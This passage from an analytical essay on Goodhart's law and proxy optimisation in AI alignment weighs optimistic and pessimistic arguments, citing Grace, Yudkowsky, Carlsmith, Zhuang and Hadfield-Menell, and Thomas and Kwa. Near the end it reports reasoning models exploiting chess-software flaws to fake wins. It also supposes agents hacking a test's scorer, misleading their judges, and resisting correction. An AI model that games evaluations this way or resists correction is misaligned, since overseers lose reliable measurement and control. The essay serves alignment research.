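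Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes closer to the inference about AI, though by another route. She points out that people's values differ even after long reflection, so "human values" cover a range. An AI system with values inside that range would be no worse for you, on average, than a future run by other people. Pessimists therefore have to show that nobody can align an AI system closely enough, not just that nobody can align one perfectly, and how close is close enough remains unknown.

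Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI system's values would ruin everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a worthless future that repeats one perfect moment. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She thinks a person writing down values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

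*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers Grace point by point. It argues that existing work already addresses her objections or that they don't apply to a slightly different version of the case for AI risk.

### From a noisy score to an imperfect goal

Put together, the optimistic inference about AI has four steps:

1. Training picks out AI systems, or their answers, that score highly on some measure.
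2. The measure tracks what people want, with some error, so score and true value correlate.
3. Stricter selection on a correlated measure keeps raising the expected true value, and the chooser gets a fixed share of the achievable gain.
4. An AI system that pursues the measure as hard as it can will therefore deliver that share of the best future.

The third step needs the premises about thin tails, harmless dependence and a fixed population. The fourth needs more, because the system itself now picks among everything it could bring about in the world, whereas in the earlier steps a developer picks among answers that a model has written. The developer measured the correlation on those answers, and nobody has a random sample of everything a very capable system could do.

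Grace's argument would fill this gap if the errors were small everywhere. Suppose the score is always within 5 points of the true value. The best option then scores at most 5 points below its true value, and the winner, the option with the highest score, scores at least as high as that. The winner's true value is at most 5 points below its own score, so the winner is at most 10 points worse than the best option, however many options there are and however the errors are distributed.

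An image generator's faces look right because each one is a typical draw. They are not evidence about what a search of every possible image would find if it picked the one a trained model scored as most face-like. A comment on Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, connects this problem to "adversarial examples", inputs that a neural network scores very highly for no reason a person would accept. Searches over a large space of inputs regularly find them. The commenter suggests that the case with normal distributions looks safe because it contains only two numbers, which gives a search nothing of this kind to exploit.

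### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. According to Arbital, a powerful system that maximises a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy most overstates the true value, even without ill will, because very high scores are unusually common there. A more capable system searches more widely, so it finds smaller loopholes.

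One of the article's examples has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have an SD of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have an SD of $100. A chooser who takes the highest estimate will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time and lose about $17 on average, compared with an average loss of $5 for a random pick. The worst options here have the widest errors, which earlier sections showed to be dangerous even when the errors are normally distributed.

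The article acknowledges the optimists' central point, that picking the highest score is the best strategy in the jointly normal case, and credits it to Garrabrant. It adds that nobody has yet written out convincing conditions under which the curse applies. Thomas and Kwa wrote their essay partly to supply such conditions.

Yudkowsky's example of a system trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness suggests what those conditions might be. A world optimised for real human happiness would contain more smiles than ours does, but it might contain only one in 10³⁰ of the smiles that are physically possible, because a system could fill the available matter with microscopic smiley faces. Maximising smiles would therefore bring no happiness. Smiles and happiness can still be positively correlated among ordinary worlds, because those worlds contain no microscopic smiley faces.

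Applied to an AI system, the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, shrinking the score, would mean treating the system's goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want and having it act cautiously where it is unsure. Arbital objects that the curse then applies to any mistake in how the developers define what the system is estimating. Suppose they define human values by some formula about human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats people's protests as evidence. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that the formula favours feeding everyone heroin. Protests then no longer affect its estimate, because it is no longer uncertain about the formula.

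### When concepts agree on ordinary cases

In 2018 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied Lewis's observation about tails to ideas, in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask whether life has meaning. Alexander still treats happiness as a meaningful concept, since everyone agrees that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. People learn the word from clear cases like these, which fit several definitions equally well, and only unusual cases reveal that their definitions differ.

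He thinks the same is true of moral theories. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. But at the extreme, the best outcome is a universe filled with euphoric nervous tissue under the utilitarian theory and endless songs of praise under the religious one.

Alexander doubts that tails coming apart is the right picture for morality. A plot of grip strength against arm strength forms an ellipse, and the people with the strongest grip still have very strong arms. But a religious person would find a universe of euphoric tissue abominable, rather than second best. Alexander compares morality to a railway network in which several lines share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

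Alexander's examples are thought experiments, not data, and they concern theories that someone follows without limit, which hardly anyone does. But they show what the optimistic argument leaves out. A positive correlation in the middle of an ellipse guarantees that the regression line keeps rising at the extremes, whereas in Alexander's railway analogy even a near-perfect correlation in the middle is compatible with any direction further out.

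A commenter suggested a cautious rule for such cases: scale several candidate theories so that they agree on ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest rating is highest. If one theory rates an option at 100 and another rates it at −50, while both rate a second option at 10, averaging favors the first option, 25 to 10, but the cautious rule picks the second. The rule gives up some possible value to avoid options on which the theories disagree most.

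### An argument that condemns people too

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures. The closest he found relies on extremal Goodhart. Even if the slightly wrong values correlate with the true ones among familiar options, a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. A maximal score is then no evidence about true value, so we should expect the average value of a random point in that space, and Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worth practically nothing.

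Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, and says that someone would have to explain much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also applies the argument to people. Classical utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have similar bodies and ways of thinking, and often the same friends, but their ideal futures are opposites, since a universe with nobody in it would completely satisfy negative utilitarians. If small differences in values ruin everything, most people should fear a future shaped by almost anyone else. They should even fear the values they might hold after an illness or a moving book.

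Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would run the future far better than a system with a worthless goal, such as making paperclips. So anyone who uses extremal Goodhart to argue that AI is dangerous needs a reason why it applies more to AI systems than to other people. Humans' shared biology might be that reason, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown it is enough.

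This is a good objection to the most general version of the pessimistic argument, but it is weaker as reassurance because it has never been tested. No human has ever had the power to rearrange the world to fit one consistent set of values, so the fact that people with different values mostly live together shows little about what happens under extreme optimisation.

### Is a share of the value enough?

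The optimistic argument also assumes that the chooser cares about expected true value. In the normal case with independent errors, the chooser gets a fraction ρ of the possible gain, which is 60% for the research funder.

Someone who values the future in proportion to how good it is might be content with 60% of an enormous gain. But they would still have a strong reason to improve the proxy first, because by the same formula, raising ρ from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the gain by half at every level of selection. So even on the optimistic assumptions, a noisy proxy could waste more value than most human mistakes.

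The assumption matters more when the outcome has to clear a bar. The table uses the funder's numbers again to compare a low bar of 50 points, the project average, with the earlier high bar of 75 points.

| Candidates | Winner is worse than average | Winner is worth 75 or more | Best candidate is worth 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 6% | Almost 100% |
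| One trillion | Under 0.001% | 55% | Almost 100% |

The proxy is excellent for the low bar. For the high bar, a pool of a million almost certainly contains a good enough project, but the funder misses it 94% of the time. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about which of these bars describes AI, and the statistics cannot settle that. Selecting on a rough proxy makes a bad result very unlikely if most of what a capable system might do is tolerable, but it will usually fail if nearly everything the system might do is disastrous.

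Even a low standard is harder to meet every time when the choice repeats. A funder who chooses 100 times from pools of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of picking at least one project worse than average. An AI system that acts thousands of times a day would need far better odds on each action to meet the standard every time.

Caring mainly about reaching a future close to the best possible one can strengthen or weaken the case for optimism. If a few futures are worth vastly more than the rest, true value has a heavy tail, and selection on a proxy with thinner-tailed errors works very well. But if only one plan in a million leads to a near-best future, and such plans score 3 SDs higher on average than the others, a pool of a million plans will typically contain one, and it will have the top score about 4% of the time. A pool of a trillion will contain about a million such plans, and one of them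 will nearly always have the top score. That last result requires the errors to remain normal almost 8 SDs out, where nobody has measured them.

### What the proxy leaves out

The share ρ comes from a model without trade-offs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study a model in which resources are limited and the proxy counts only some of the features that people value. They prove that maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, because cutting those features frees resources for the ones it counts.

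Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) illustrates the model with happiness, x, and beauty, y. Value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

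The proxy therefore captures 64% of the best total, close to the funder's share. But this figure depends on how many features the proxy ignores and how the features combine. With five features under the same limit, the best total is 10, and a chooser who counts only one feature reaches 4. If value is the product of happiness and beauty rather than their sum, the best world is worth 11 and the chooser's world is worth 0. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one component can destroy everything fits better if value is more like a product, while Grace's doubts make most sense if it is more like a sum.

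Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim that, under a mathematical condition called compactness, optimizing the proxy too far eventually does serious harm. Neth finds the condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and in his example beauty cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a lowest possible level, although a proxy can clearly do harm there too. The position of the floor matters a great deal for AI risk, because if one of the neglected features is the number of people alive, reaching its floor would be a catastrophe.

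### A random plan from a capable system

With independent errors, selection can do no worse in expectation than a random pick. In the comments on Thomas and Kwa's post, Kwa and a critic debated whether that makes selection harmless. Kwa thought the critic was imagining a random policy as an agent too clumsy to do much harm. He instead had in mind a language model that has learned from text but has not yet been trained to be helpful or safe. If that later training adds no value, the developer is left with a model as unaligned as the raw one, which is already a bad result. For a superintelligent system, he thought a random outcome could be a disaster.

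Both sides can accept the theorem, since it only compares the selected option with the average of the pool. The average ordinary research proposal is a decent project, but if the pool is everything a superintelligent system could do with the planet, the average outcome probably has no people in it. A guarantee of doing no worse than a random choice is therefore less reassuring the more powerful the system is.

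### Rating AI-written safety proposals

Several AI safety researchers take seriously a plan to have AI systems write the research that would make later systems safe. Thomas and Kwa apply their result to a simplified version of this plan, in which someone draws random 10,000-bit documents (about 200 words of English) and keeps one that human experts rate very highly. The true value V is the good that the document's proposal would do, and the error X is how much the rating overstates it.

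If a proposal's value V and its rating error X are independent and selection is extremely strong, getting a proposal better than a random one depends on the tails of both. If value is light-tailed, the errors must not be heavy-tailed. If value is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have much heavier tails than value does. Nobody knows which kind of tail value has, so Thomas and Kwa recommend making the errors light-tailed. On this model, a large part of the alignment problem becomes finding a judge of complicated plans that has light-tailed errors and is not itself dangerous.

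The argument bears on a disagreement between the researchers John Wentworth, on one side, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, on the other, about whether judging a proposal is much easier than writing one. If it is, experts can rate plans they could not have produced, and their rating errors may stay small. If it isn't, strong selection will favour proposals that seem better than they are.

Limiting ratings to a scale from 1 to 10 does not solve the problem, because the model measures error in units of true value, not in marks. Suppose that among 1,000 proposals rated 9, all but one are worth 9 and the last would cause a disaster worth −10,000. The average proposal rated 9 is then worth about −1. When ratings are capped but there is no limit to how bad a proposal can be, the worst proposals give the errors a heavy tail, and the errors cannot be independent of the true value. A judge would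 have to recognise disastrous proposals very reliably, however rare they are.

Thomas and Kwa expect other kinds of dependence between value and error too. Complicated plans probably vary more in value and are harder to judge. This does no harm if the spreads of value and error grow in the same proportion, as with the funder's fields of different importance, but it does harm if the spread of error grows faster. Good proposals might also be easier to judge, for example when they come with a formal proof that a computer can check.

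A reader objected that training is not the same as selecting for high ratings, since training has tendencies of its own that could favour good plans. The reply was that somebody would have to engineer those tendencies to favour true value over error, because the system receives only the sum of the two. The starting assumption was that training does about as well as selection, based on experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the two methods behaved alike. That seems sensible for models as weak as theirs, but the experiments did not cover systems that understand their judges well enough to mislead them.

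### Unknown tails as a case for alarm

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the uncertainty about tails to argue for limits on AI development. Trained models never perfectly satisfy the objective their developers set, because a finite network cannot represent every solution, training data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want, so there will always be a gap between intention and result. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know the tails of that gap's distribution, or where further optimisation starts to do harm. The paper concludes that harmful Goodhart effects are "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI and calls for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early.

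The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, because tests on a finite pool cannot rule out a downturn in a larger one, as the reward-model experiments showed. The conclusion about the default is less secure, because someone who doesn't know what the tails look like also doesn't know whether they are bad. The paper's reason for expecting bad tails is that a complicated goal leaves many directions in which the gap can grow. That makes large errors plausible but doesn't establish how they compare with large true values. The proposed limit has a related problem, since nobody can tell whether it is early enough without knowing where the harm begins.

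To get from a bad choice to a loss of human control, the paper also needs the premise that capable agents tend to acquire resources and resist correction, because doing so helps with almost any goal. The statistics of selection don't imply this. A funder with terrible reviewers wastes money, but it can still cancel the proposals it funded.

### Do observed failures look like noise?

Some recorded failures fit the noise model badly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites experiments in which developers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. When the models inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

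A small formula shows why this matters for selection. Let v be the share of games that a system wins honestly, and h the share of its remaining games in which it cheats successfully. Its score is

v + h × (1 − v).

If all systems cheat at the same rate, below 100%, the score still ranks them by honest skill. If the rates differ, strict selection favours cheats. For example, a system that wins 10% of its games honestly and cheats successfully in 90% of the rest scores 91%, beating an honest system that wins 85%. Selection fails because weaker players have more games left to cheat in, so the error depends on the true value. Heavy tails are not the cause, since the error can never exceed 100 points.

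A system could also attack the measurement itself. For example, an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test might break into the machine that marks the test to find out how the scorer works.

An agent that learns how a scorer works can raise its score without getting better at the task. The equation U = V + X does not model this, because candidates in the regressional model do not investigate how they are measured. This behavior is closer to the causal and adversarial variants of Goodhart's law. Even if the scorer's errors on ordinary attempts had thin tails, we could not infer from that how often agents would raise their scores this way.

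### The optimists' best reply

Optimists can accept all of this and still point out that the worst results assume unlimited selection on a proxy that nobody corrects. Developers can inspect what was selected, find where the score no longer tracks value, and repair the measure before selecting again. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model in several rounds would recover some of the lost value. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also has a hopeful result, in which people who optimise gradually and keep changing which features the proxy counts end up fairly well off.

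Grace adds an economic reason to expect such restraint. If systems that relentlessly maximise a goal tend to have bad side effects, customers will notice the smaller side effects and prefer systems that stick to familiar methods. She imagines AI systems that plan how to keep a supermarket chain profitable without ever considering how to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers did not build them to behave that way. She concedes that the market would probably still favour systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

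This reply is strong where mistakes are visible and reversible. A developer can withdraw a slightly worse chatbot, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody if a program checks it first. The reply is much weaker for a safety proposal whose flaw the experts cannot see, because another round of expert ratings would repeat the mistake. It fails for a system that can prevent people from correcting it, and for any plan that people can carry out only once.
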